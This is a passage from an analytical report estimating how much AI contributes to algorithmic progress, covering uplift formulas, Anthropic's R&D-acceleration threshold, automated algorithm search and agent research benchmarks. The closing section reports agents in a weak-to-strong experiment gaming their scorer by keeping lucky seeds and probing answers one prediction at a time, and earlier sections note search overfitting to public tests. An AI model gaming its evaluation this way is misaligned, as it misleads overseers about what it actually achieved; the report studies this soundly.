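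Kwa's rough correction for verbosity, a factor of 1.83, lowers the uplift further to about 2.1, or to between 1.84 and 2.08 with code of mixed importance. Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more of the increase in code per person, which rose from 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters, because AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that rise and the newer models didn't seem much wordier.

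His colleague Nate Rush is less convinced. If AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has closer to 2.5 times as much useful code, which gives an uplift of 1.6 by the same formula. However, Kwa's calculation assumes that AI gives no help outside coding. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

### Adding compute

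To get from researchers to progress, Kwa borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, which appears with its reasoning in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here means how fast researchers work, and compute means the computing power available for experiments. Doubling both doubles the rate of progress. Doubling the researchers' speed alone raises the rate by only 46%, because they still have the same compute for their experiments.

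An uplift of 2.83 therefore gives a progress speed-up of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, so AI's counterfactual share is 1 − 1/1.77, or about 44%. If AI code is 1.83 times as verbose, the speed-up falls to about 1.5 and the share to 33%.

The table shows AI's counterfactual share of algorithmic progress for several values of researcher uplift. These shares are calculated from disputed assumptions, and nobody has measured them. Greenblatt chose his exponents by judgement, and he also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

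| Source of the uplift figure | Uplift | Share if labour exponent is 0.3 | Share if 0.55 | Share if 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's own guess for Mythos Preview | 1.55 | 12% | 21% | 26% |
| Eight times the code, corrected for verbosity | 2.09 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| Eight times the code, uncorrected | 2.83 | 27% | 44% | 52% |
| Anthropic staff on Mythos Preview | 4 | 34% | 53% | 62% |
| Anthropic staff on an internal model, October 2026 | 12 | 53% | 75% | 82% |

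The last two rows probably overstate AI's share because they are calculated as if self-reported productivity gains applied to every researcher and all of their work.

The exponents can be checked against company budgets. Cunningham and colleagues note that if a company spends its money to get as much research as possible, the exponent on each input equals that input's share of research spending. They cite an estimate that researcher salaries were about a third of the cost of training models. An exponent of one third would reduce the 44% to 29%. But that cost seems to include final training runs as well as research, so salaries may be a larger share of research spending alone.

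The OpenAI survey allows another check, which is crude but doesn't depend on counting lines of code. The median researcher surveyed would trade 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, for coding agents. If those two losses would slow progress equally and the exponents on compute and labour add up to 1, then the exponent on labour is about 0.41, the agents make progress 1.23 times as fast, and AI's share is 19%. Losing 40% of a team probably does less harm than slowing everyone down by 40%, so the exponent on researchers' speed could be higher.

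Agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. If they took 10% of research compute, removing them would free those chips, so the speed-up would be about 1.69 instead of 1.77, and AI assistance would account for 41% of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research budgets that companies spend on running agents. They cite an OpenAI statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

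Growth in compute can also make progress much faster without changing AI's share. In an example from Kwa, compute grows eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5. Progress becomes about five times as fast, but AI accounts for only a factor of two. Removing AI would halve the rate of progress whether or not compute had grown.

### Anthropic's threshold of a doubling

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which it would regard its AI as dangerously good at AI research. According to the system card for Mythos Preview (a report published with the model in April 2026), the model would have to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or to speed up AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling it. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, so a doubling that came from buying more chips or hiring more people would not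 meet the threshold.

If AI doubles the pace of progress, its counterfactual share of that progress is one half. Kwa quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the acceleration from Mythos Preview was "well short of" a sustained doubling and came mainly from engineering rather than research judgement.

This doesn't contradict Kwa's 44%, partly because the threshold covers all AI progress, including progress from larger training runs. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to training compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithmic part, overall progress doubles when algorithmic progress is 2.5 times as fast, which requires an uplift of about 5.3. AI's share of algorithmic progress would then be 60%.

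The card also cites a survey in which staff reported a productivity gain of about fourfold. If that gain is real, Greenblatt's formula implies that overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast, so Anthropic could accept the survey result and still deny that the pace of progress has doubled.

Anthropic's own conversion gives far less weight to labour. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace of progress would require an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", which suggests about 40. If the speedup in progress is the uplift raised to a fixed exponent, that exponent is only 0.19, so an uplift of 4 speeds up progress 1.3 times and AI's share is about 23%. Redwood Research is very sceptical that staff working 40 times as fast would only double the pace. It thinks a doubling would require an uplift of around 5, and understands that a model from the AI Futures Project,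 a forecasting group, would imply around 8.

The disagreement matters more as staff report larger gains. If the twelvefold figure from October 2026 were a true uplift, Greenblatt's formula would imply that overall progress was almost three times as fast, well past the company's own threshold. An exponent of 0.19 would imply that it was only 1.6 times as fast, still below the threshold. The result depends on an elasticity that the April card doesn't disclose.

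The card gives more detail on how Anthropic measured progress. Anthropic built its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, using about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and compared the recent rate of improvement with the earlier one. Progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where Anthropic placed the break between the two periods. Few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well, so its score is quite uncertain.

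Anthropic credits people with the improvement. Staff involved told the company in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from the models available at the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support publicly, because the details are commercially sensitive. External reviewers received more detail. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says an unusually large increase in training compute is another possible explanation. He thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

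Some Anthropic staff at first believed Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had thought, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

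The card also makes a weaker argument, that any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so even a speed-up caused by AI would not show that Mythos Preview itself can speed up progress. Redwood Research replies that if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause more.

Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a qualitative judgement by the officer responsible for the policy, who talked to employees, watched how they worked, and decided that the model didn't seem close to replacing them. The card gives examples of the model's mistakes but not the wording of the productivity question or the number of people who answered it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier risk report, the evidence that Anthropic shared privately included results from its internal monitoring for signs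 of acceleration.

Later models have not changed the official conclusion. In July 2026, Anthropic said in the card for Opus 5 that the model was comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research and didn't cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration. This suggests that the company puts AI's share of overall progress below roughly half, but we can't tell whether it believes the share is 10% or 45%.

### Whether chips or people limit research

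Greenblatt's formula assumes that labour and compute can partly replace each other. If they can't, faster researchers will just spend more time waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to test this assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by looking at how AI companies responded to changing prices.

Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying many more chips per researcher. In the constant-elasticity model, this gives

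ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The slope of the line is the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu fitted it to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Because some of these companies are young, that gave them only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They found an elasticity of 2.58, which means that compute and labour replace each other easily.

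They then tried a second specification, which replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that compute could support (research compute divided by training compute). They did this because a test of a new method may be informative only if it is close in size to the models the company trains, and those models keep growing. The elasticity became −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace such experiments at all.

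A hypothetical example shows how the same behaviour can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company gives each researcher 100 times as much of it. This strong response to the lower price suggests an elasticity of 2. But suppose the company's largest training runs have also grown 1,000-fold. A full-size experiment then costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and each researcher can run a tenth as many. Spending on experiments has still risen tenfold relative to spending on staff, which suggests the company can't easily replace experiments with more researchers. Measured in full-size experiments, the elasticity is 0.5.

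Neither estimate rests on good data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. A different ratio wouldn't matter if it were constant, but if the true ratio changed much over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second is more affected, because a fixed ratio means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second estimate's equation, which helps explain why the equation fits the data almost perfectly. The headcounts include staff who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

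Whitfill and Wu report that their results held up in several checks, such as leaving out 2024 or using only DeepMind's data. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the first elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call this qualitatively similar, but the new estimate is below 1 and close to the Cobb-Douglas case.

AI's counterfactual share depends considerably on the elasticity. With a researcher uplift of 2.83 and the same initial weight of 0.55 on labour, the share is 48% at an elasticity of 2.58, 44% at 1, 36% at 0.5 and nothing at zero, where progress depends entirely on the supply of experiments.

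Newer work has not settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, describe the 2025 findings as inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) presents an economic model that assumes research tasks are poor substitutes for each other, but it leaves shortages of experiment compute to future research.

Companies could learn more by giving teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, though Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. They could reduce the cost by using AI agents in place of some of the extra researchers. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling either one alone would add little but doubling both would add a lot, researchers and compute are poor substitutes for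 each other.

### Whether AI can get by with fewer experiments

Researchers who think faster may waste less compute. Whitfill and Wu suggest that extra labour could go into choosing experiments more carefully, designing them better, and working out the details in small runs before a large one. Their second specification includes a factor for extrapolating from small experiments to large ones. If a company can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth of the full size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. A fixed factor wouldn't change their conclusion, but an AI that kept getting better at extrapolating would ease the compute shortage.

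In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland defend the value of labour by imagining an AI company with the same total compute as today's leaders but far fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less algorithmic progress than today's leaders should expect a company with a huge number of fast automated researchers to make much more.

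The comparison shows that labour has mattered up to now, but the gains from adding more could be smaller. A laboratory with ten researchers and 10,000 chips would probably benefit a great deal from hiring ten more researchers, while one with 10,000 researchers and ten chips would not. Today's companies are somewhere in between, and nobody knows how far they are from the point where more labour stops helping.

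AI can also reduce the compute each experiment needs, for example by writing code that uses chips more efficiently. If experiments needed 20% less compute, the same chips could run 1.25 times as many. Under Greenblatt's formula, the speed-up would then rise from 1.77 to 1.96, and AI's share from 44% to 49%. But if the same improvement also reduces the compute needed for the main training run, the company will probably train a larger model. Full-size experiments would then grow too, and the company could run only as many of them as before. Reducing the compute per experiment therefore helps most when small experiments are informative.

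A researcher who tests only small models may discard an improvement whose benefit depends on scale. Anthropic says it has to test promising ideas at scale before relying on them, and gives this as a reason why productivity gains don't translate fully into progress. Better judgement can reduce the number of large tests, but it doesn't remove the need for them.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute. In that case, better algorithms invented by AI could produce no gain until the company had enough chips to use them. They also suggest a less pessimistic reading of the evidence for scale-dependence, that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because companies were scaling up and had good reason to look for them. If compute stopped growing, people and AI systems might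 search for other kinds of improvement, and past data can't show how many they would find.

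## Testing what automated search can discover

The estimates so far mostly treat AI as an assistant to researchers, but AI can also look for better algorithms without a person choosing each experiment. In automated search, a program changes an algorithm, runs the new version, scores it against a fixed measure and keeps the change if the score improves. It then tries another change to the best version.

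### Why search needs a fast and reliable score

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a search system built around the company's Gemini language models. It keeps a database of programs and their scores. In each round, the system puts some promising programs into a prompt, and the models write new versions. Automatic tests score the new versions, which then go into the database. A small, fast model supplies a wide range of ideas, and a larger one supplies fewer but better ones.

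Automated search is impractical when each trial takes too long to score. In Karpathy's autoresearch project, an agent improved the training of a small language model. Each trial took about five minutes, so the agent ran about 700 of them in about two days. If each trial had taken a day, the search would have lasted almost two years.

The score must also be reliable, because a search that tries many changes will find some that look good by luck. If a useless change has a 1% chance of appearing to help, 700 useless changes will produce about seven false discoveries. According to Cunningham and Shetty, autoresearch even kept some changes to the random seed. A seed only fixes the random choices in a training run, so a gain from changing it is almost certainly luck.

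A search can also raise the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. They rescored the best programs for programming contest problems on hidden tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning their gains on the public tests didn't carry over to the hidden ones. On one problem, a system raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests, while another gained 1,606.

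*MLS-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can improve parts of machine-learning systems, and it closes a similar loophole. Agents could get higher scores by making the model bigger, so the benchmark rejects submissions that exceed a size limit.

Quick tests usually use small models, so a search can miss improvements that only appear in larger ones. Karpathy's answer, as Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, is to have many agents tune small models and move the most promising changes to larger and larger ones. This should filter out gains that fade with size, but it can't recover an idea that looked bad in the first test.

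### What earlier searches found

Automated search is older than coding agents. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google introduced a well-known form of neural architecture search, in which one network proposes designs for another. They trained 12,800 designs in their search for an image classifier.

Later searches usually chose from a menu of parts that people had already narrowed down to good ones. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar picked designs at random from such menus and did at least as well as one leading search method on both text prediction and image recognition. If random choice does that well, much of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the menu. Architecture search later produced successful image models, especially for phones, but the largest language models still use variants of the human-designed Transformer.

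Some smaller discoveries did reach large language models. In 2017 a Google search for activation functions found Swish, which multiplies an input x by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with x:

Swish(x) = x × 1/(1 + e^(−βx))

Other researchers had already proposed Swish with β = 1 under another name. In 2020 Noam Shazeer combined Swish with a gating mechanism, and Meta's LLaMA models use the result. Credit for this component is therefore hard to divide between the researchers and the automated search that popularised Swish.

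ReLU², one of the techniques that speedrun entrants borrowed, has a similar history. An evolutionary search at Google introduced it to language models in 2021, so a little of the speedrun gain credited to people came from automated search.

Lion, an optimiser that Google researchers published in 2023, came from a search over short programs. The researchers removed redundant steps from the winning program by hand. Lion uses only the direction of each parameter's suggested change, not its size, and needs less memory than Adam, the usual optimiser. The company MosaicML used Lion to train a 7-billion-parameter language model, but most published recipes for large models still use a version of Adam or, more recently, Muon.

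### What language models have found

The best-known result from AlphaEvolve is a faster kernel for training Gemini. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip, in this case multiplying large matrices. The new version ran 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, so the operation must have taken up only about 5% of that time. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

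Like the Hiverge and Locus speedrun records, neither result is algorithmic progress on a strict definition, and both are small compared with the overall trend. At the threefold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, the field gains 1% about every three days. But saving 1% on Gemini's training is worth a lot of money, and Google DeepMind says the search took days, while expert engineers would have needed weeks.

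Google DeepMind's follow-up post, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that the company now regularly uses the system to design its AI chips. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for which data a fast memory should discard, a job that had taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models. These are Google's own claims, and the post doesn't report how much work Klarna had put into the original code. A search will find far more to improve in code that nobody has optimised.

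Other systems add to the basic loop. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) presents DeepEvolve, which researches a problem before writing code. It improved the starting algorithms across nine scientific benchmarks. TTT-Discover, from January 2026, trains the language model during the search. Its kernel for AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, beat the best human versions by more than 15%. The engineers who had set the task considered the result legitimate and said the kernel's strategy was similar to that of the best human entries "but executed better".

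Autoresearch is closer to algorithmic progress, because it scored changes by how well a model learned in a fixed time. Its agent could edit one 630-line file. It tried roughly 700 changes, and about 20 were worth keeping. Together, these cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by about 11%, or around half a percent each. They included new values for the optimiser's constants and an extra multiplier in the attention mechanism. Karpathy, who had not found these changes himself, called them real but not groundbreaking. In a later round, he told the agent to take ideas from the nanoGPT speedrun. The agent then also wrote new architecture code, some of which helped, and the training time fell from 1.8 hours to 1.65.

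The largest gains come from a test that Anthropic gives each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement and isn't a speed-up of real training. The nanoGPT speedrun community had collectively cut its training time about 32-fold by April 2026. A model that achieves 52× in a single test probably started from slow code and didn't necessarily discover more than that community did. Comparing models with each other is more informative, since the test stayed the same. Comparing them with people covers only a few hours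 of work, so it doesn't show whether models or people would be ahead after a month.

### Whether agents do more than tune

Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the older field of automated machine learning, which includes architecture search and tuning a model's settings. He replied that the old architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet.

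In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested part of this claim on Karpathy's task. They extracted 14 settings from his code, such as the learning rate and the number of layers, and ran each search method three times, with 24 hours of chip time per run. The methods included TPE and CMA-ES, standard tuning programs that use the results so far to estimate which settings will work well. The score measures how badly the trained model predicts text, so lower is better.

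| Method | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Starting code | 0.991 |
| Small open model choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random settings | 0.9873 |
| Same open model editing the code freely | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing the code freely | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES with Opus 4.6 stepping in on 30% of trials | 0.9739 |

The open model did worse than random choice when it could only pick settings, but much better when it could edit the code. Opus 4.6 came within 0.0002 of TPE, an ordinary tuning method, and the gap was far smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The comparison left out the time needed to run the language models. In early 2026, then, ordinary tuning software could apparently have found gains about as large as a leading agent's, though stronger models have come out since and one of them might well beat TPE. Combining CMA-ES with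 a language model worked best, perhaps because CMA-ES keeps careful track of past trials while the language model supplies some knowledge of how Transformers train.

Pelleriti and colleagues found a similar pattern on mathematical problems. They took programs from partway through a search and tuned their numerical settings with a standard method, using only 24 trials each. For 13 of 15 programs, the tuned version matched or beat the best program from the full search. Tuning was also the most common edit the language models made, although edits that changed a program's structure had about 1.55 times the odds of raising the score. About 30% of the lines added during a typical run were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the search.

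This reduces the credit due to AI but doesn't eliminate it. AI's counterfactual share of a gain is small if someone would otherwise have found it with cheap software, but often nobody would have run the software. *Agentic Optimization* (2026), a study of engineering design, attributes part of the agents' advantage to tuning that a practitioner would otherwise skip.

### Shallow and deep improvements

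Researchers often describe the improvements that agents find as shallow. A shallow improvement applies a familiar technique to existing code, for example by replacing a slow loop with a fast library call. A deep improvement, such as the Muon optimiser, needs a new idea or an unexpected connection between fields, and other researchers can build on it.

The size of a gain has little to do with how deep the discovery behind it is. In AlgoTune, a benchmark that asks language models to speed up numerical programs, a model achieved a 142-fold speed-up on one graph problem by replacing plain Python with calls to a standard linear algebra library. Cunningham and Shetty cite similar findings from GSO, a software optimisation benchmark for agents, where agents made surface-level gains but didn't discover new algorithms. They also point to RE-Bench, METR's comparison of people and agents on AI research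 tasks, where agents improved faster at first and then levelled off, while people kept improving.

Those benchmarks date from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved a lot since. MLS-Bench, from May 2026, still found that leading agents usually fail to match the best human methods when asked to invent a new method, even when given the code for existing ones. The agents, particularly the weaker ones, were better at tuning and applying known techniques.

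*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested stronger models. It gave agents ten research projects, each with its own method of producing a model, such as a training algorithm. An agent had four hours on one chip to improve the method. The researchers then ran the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the result with a test the agent could not run. A score of 0.1 means the agent's version matched the original, and 1 means it reached a theoretical optimum, such as perfect accuracy.

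Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, at 0.250, and the average over all six models was 0.166. In 124 of 290 attempts the score was below 0.1, which means the agent had made the algorithm worse or produced nothing usable. The scores may understate how well the agents did, because a score of 1 is impossible on some tasks. For example, a small model won't solve every programming problem however well it is trained. Chi and colleagues also had no human attempts for comparison.

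A language model classified 263 of the agents' submissions by what they changed. Of these, 141 altered only the settings of the run, such as its length or learning rate. The other 122 changed how the model learned, such as the loss it minimised or the rule for updating it, and these averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group. Agents built on better models attempted the second kind of change more often, which partly explains the difference.

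The results varied a lot between tasks. In one, the original code trained a model to solve puzzles by trial and error, and the model solved 17% of them. Some agents instead had a program work out the best moves and trained the model to copy them, which raised the rate to 100%. This change took some insight into the problem, but it works only where a program can compute the right answer.

On the task of training a small model to write code, the original algorithm scored 12.7%. Only two of the 29 combinations of model and effort setting beat it, and the better one scored 13.8%. An agent made a much larger improvement in training a model on human preferences, raising the score for following instructions from 42% to 62%. Agents can therefore sometimes improve a training algorithm substantially in four hours, but the largest gains may partly reflect weak starting points. The test also predates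 the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty built a simple model in which agents can find only some of the possible improvements. They compare the improvements to apples on a tree. An agent picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while a person picks more slowly but can reach every branch.

Suppose that a share λ of the possible gains is within the agent's reach. Let h be the amount spent on people and a the amount spent on agents. Each unit of spending finds a constant proportion of whatever remains within reach, so returns diminish as the easy finds run out. If the unit is chosen so that people search at a rate of 1, one unit spent on people alone leaves e^(−1), or 37%, of the gains unfound. An agent searches r times as fast. The share of gains still unfound is then

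U = λe^(−h−ra) + (1−λ)e^(−h)

Both people and agents reduce the first term, which covers the low apples. Only people reduce the second.

To find the best plan, compare what a little more spending on each would bring. Extra spending on agents finds gains at the rate rλe^(−h−ra). Extra spending on people finds them at the rate U, because people can find anything that remains. At the start, the agent's rate is rλ and the human rate is 1, so the company should begin with agents if rλ is more than 1. It should switch when the two rates are equal:

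rλe^(−h−ra) = λe^(−h−ra) + (1−λ)e^(−h)

Dividing both sides by e^(−h) removes h, so the switching point doesn't depend on how much people have already done. Rearranging gives the amount to spend on agents before switching:

a* = (1/r) × ln[λ(r−1)/(1−λ)]

If 60% of the gains are within the agent's reach and it is ten times as fast per unit of spending, then a* = ln(13.5)/10, or about 0.26. At that point the agent has found about 56% of all gains. The remaining 44% consists of the 40% it can't reach and the 0.6/13.5, or about 4%, that it could still find. Spending another 0.26 units on the same agent would therefore find only about 4% more.

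The table shows how the result depends on the two assumptions.

| Share of gains within reach | Agent's speed relative to people | Spending on agents before the switch | Gains unfound at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10× | 0.08 | 89% |
| 60% | 10× | 0.26 | 44% |
| 60% | 100× | 0.05 | 40% |
| 90% | 10× | 0.44 | 11% |

In this model, making the agent ten times faster again adds little progress, because it was already finding nearly every improvement it could. Enabling it to find harder improvements adds much more. A fall in the price of running agents would therefore contribute less than a new agent with that ability.

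In the model, credit is also hard to divide when people and agents can find the same things. With a total budget of 1, the best plan spends 0.26 on agents and 0.74 on people, and together they find 79% of the gains. Without the spending on agents, people would have found 52%, so the agents' counterfactual share is 34%. Without the spending on people, agents would have found 56%, so people's share is 29%. The two shares sum to 63% because either side could have found many of the easy gains without the other. A Shapley division gives agents 52% of the credit and people 48%, even though agents received only about a quarter of the budget.

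### One-time jumps and lasting acceleration

Most economic models of AI research treat AI either as something that makes people faster or as a cheap substitute for them. In both cases, better AI causes a lasting increase in the rate of progress. In the apple-picking model, a new agent causes a single jump, after which progress returns to its old rate. People find the same proportion of the remaining gains with each unit of spending, whether or not an agent has already searched for them.

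Suppose a company spends one unit a year on people. Without agents, they would need about 0.81 years to bring the unfound share down to 44%. If agents do it almost at once, the company gains a constant lead of 0.81 years. If AI instead makes the people 1.5 times as fast, the lead starts at zero, but after about 20 months it reaches 0.81 years and keeps growing.

AI's share of the progress then depends on the period measured. In the first year, the company makes as much progress as people alone would have made in 1.81 years, and the agents account for 0.81 of that, or 45%. After five years with no better agent, they account for 0.81 of 5.81 years' progress, or 14%. An estimate of AI's share made just after a new model's release could therefore be much too high as a forecast.

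In practice, the two patterns may be hard to tell apart. Companies release new models every few months, and each one may cause another jump before the effect of the last has faded. Agents also help people with their own work, which the apple-picking model leaves out. For these reasons, Cunningham and Shetty expect total progress to look fairly smooth.

An AI company could test the apple-picking model by freezing one agent and running it repeatedly on the same training code. The model would fit if the gains stopped within days and resumed only when the company switched to a newer agent, but not if the old agent kept finding improvements at a steady rate. The company would have to stop adding human discoveries during the test, since the agent could build on them.

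### Whether an agent's reach is fixed

An agent's reach probably isn't fixed, because a company can extend it to some extent by spending more on each attempt. Current models have an effort setting that controls how long they reason. In the tests by Chi and colleagues, going from the lowest setting to the highest raised the share of submissions that changed how the model learned from 8% to 64%, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196. Only OpenAI's models offered the lowest setting, so the comparison is imperfect, but among those models the average score rose at every step.

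Human discoveries can extend it too. Prime Intellect found that agents on the optimiser track of the nanoGPT speedrun were good at tuning settings and combining methods, but needed new human records to keep improving. An agent could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. A person who finds a new optimiser also adds low apples to the tree, because agents can then search for its best settings and combine it with other methods. People and agents then help each other, and the returns to human work should rise as agents improve. The basic model rules this out because it treats every improvement as independent.

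The rise from 3× to 52× in Anthropic's test suggests that newer models have greater reach, though the test can't separate reach from speed. The speedrun evidence is a little clearer, since Fable 5 came much closer to the human record than GPT-5.5 did when neither could see human entries. Fable 5 also ran for much longer, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the difference, because in this model of search, agents with the same reach eventually level off at the same point, whatever their speed.

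Nobody has a good measurement of λ. Cunningham and Shetty instead describe reach by the amount of human work an agent can match before it runs out of ideas. For agents of March 2026, they put this at about a week of professional work in one place and around a month in another, based on "a very loose reading of the evidence". They also expect reach to vary between kinds of research. Agents should do well with prompts and tools, which they can test cheaply, and worse in pre-training, where finding out whether a change works at scale is slow and expensive.

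In a second version of the model, the agents' reach can grow. Each generation of agents finds every improvement within its reach, and those improvements extend the reach of the next generation. Let β be the increase in reach per unit of gains, and f the new gains found per unit of extra reach. Progress by agents alone sustains itself only if β × f is greater than 1.

For example, suppose β is 2 and f is 0.6, so their product is 1.2. If one generation's reach rises by 0.1, the next rises by 0.12, the one after by 0.144, and so on. If f is only 0.4, the product is 0.8, and the increases shrink to 0.08 and then 0.064. The increases would add up to no more than 0.5, and further progress would have to come from people. Cunningham and Shetty present this version only as a proof of concept. To apply it, researchers would need to know how many improvements lie just beyond the reach of current agents,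 which a benchmark that records what agents have already found can't measure.

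## Testing whether agents can carry out a research project

An automated search needs a numerical measure of success that someone has already chosen, which most research projects don't have at the start. Suppose the team from the earlier example finds that its new optimiser's advantage shrinks in larger models and wants to know why. It has to think of possible causes and design an experiment to distinguish between them. If the result is strange, the team has to work out whether it is a real discovery or comes from a bug. Then it has to decide when the evidence is good enough to act on.

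Researchers ran several tests of agents on research projects in 2026. In two, agents beat people at AI safety problems that were scored automatically. In another, agents failed to answer questions from two ordinary machine-learning papers. These tests don't measure algorithmic progress directly, but they require largely the same skills.

### A weak model teaching a strong one

In April 2026 Anthropic published what it calls the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, so safety researchers study whether a weak model can train a stronger one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to a group of agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The weak model had about 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one about 4 billion. Both had to judge which of two chatbot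 replies was better, and the strong model had to learn from the weak model's imperfect judgements without seeing the correct answers.

The score has a floor, which is how well the weak model does by itself, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The performance gap recovered is

PGR = (strong model's score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a strong model scoring 64.6% would have recovered 23% of the gap, and one scoring 79.4% would have recovered 97%.

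The two percentages in that example come from the experiment, but the accuracies are invented. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97%. The agents and their experiments cost about $18,000. They shared findings on a forum, reused each other's code and followed no set workflow. A fixed sequence of steps had worked worse in earlier trials because it made agents start full training runs before testing the ideas behind them.

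One of the agents' unusual methods compared the strong model's internal representations of the training examples, and favoured examples whose weak label matched the labels of similar ones. It recovered 75% of the gap. Wen and colleagues say that they had expected failure in many of the directions where agents succeeded.

The comparison with people was less even than the percentages suggest. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They also tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to start from. More tuning probably wouldn't have closed the gap, but people who were free to invent methods might have done much better.

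Anthropic acknowledges that people chose the problem and created the scoring rubric, and describes setting the direction as their only meaningful role. That seems to understate their contribution. Wen and colleagues put substantial effort into making the datasets hard to cheat on. They also gave each agent a different broad direction to explore. Without those directions, the agents concentrated on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score.

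The agents still cheated, in ways the researchers hadn't predicted. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. When the task was to judge computer programs, they ran the programs to see if they worked, so they no longer needed the weak model.

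The 97% is less convincing than a result on new data would be, because the agents could check their score so often. *Import AI 454* (Clark, 2026) quotes results from applying the agents' best method to other subjects, where it recovered 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding. The coding figure was still double the human baseline. Another method worked in maths but failed in coding, because it relied on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much worse for code.

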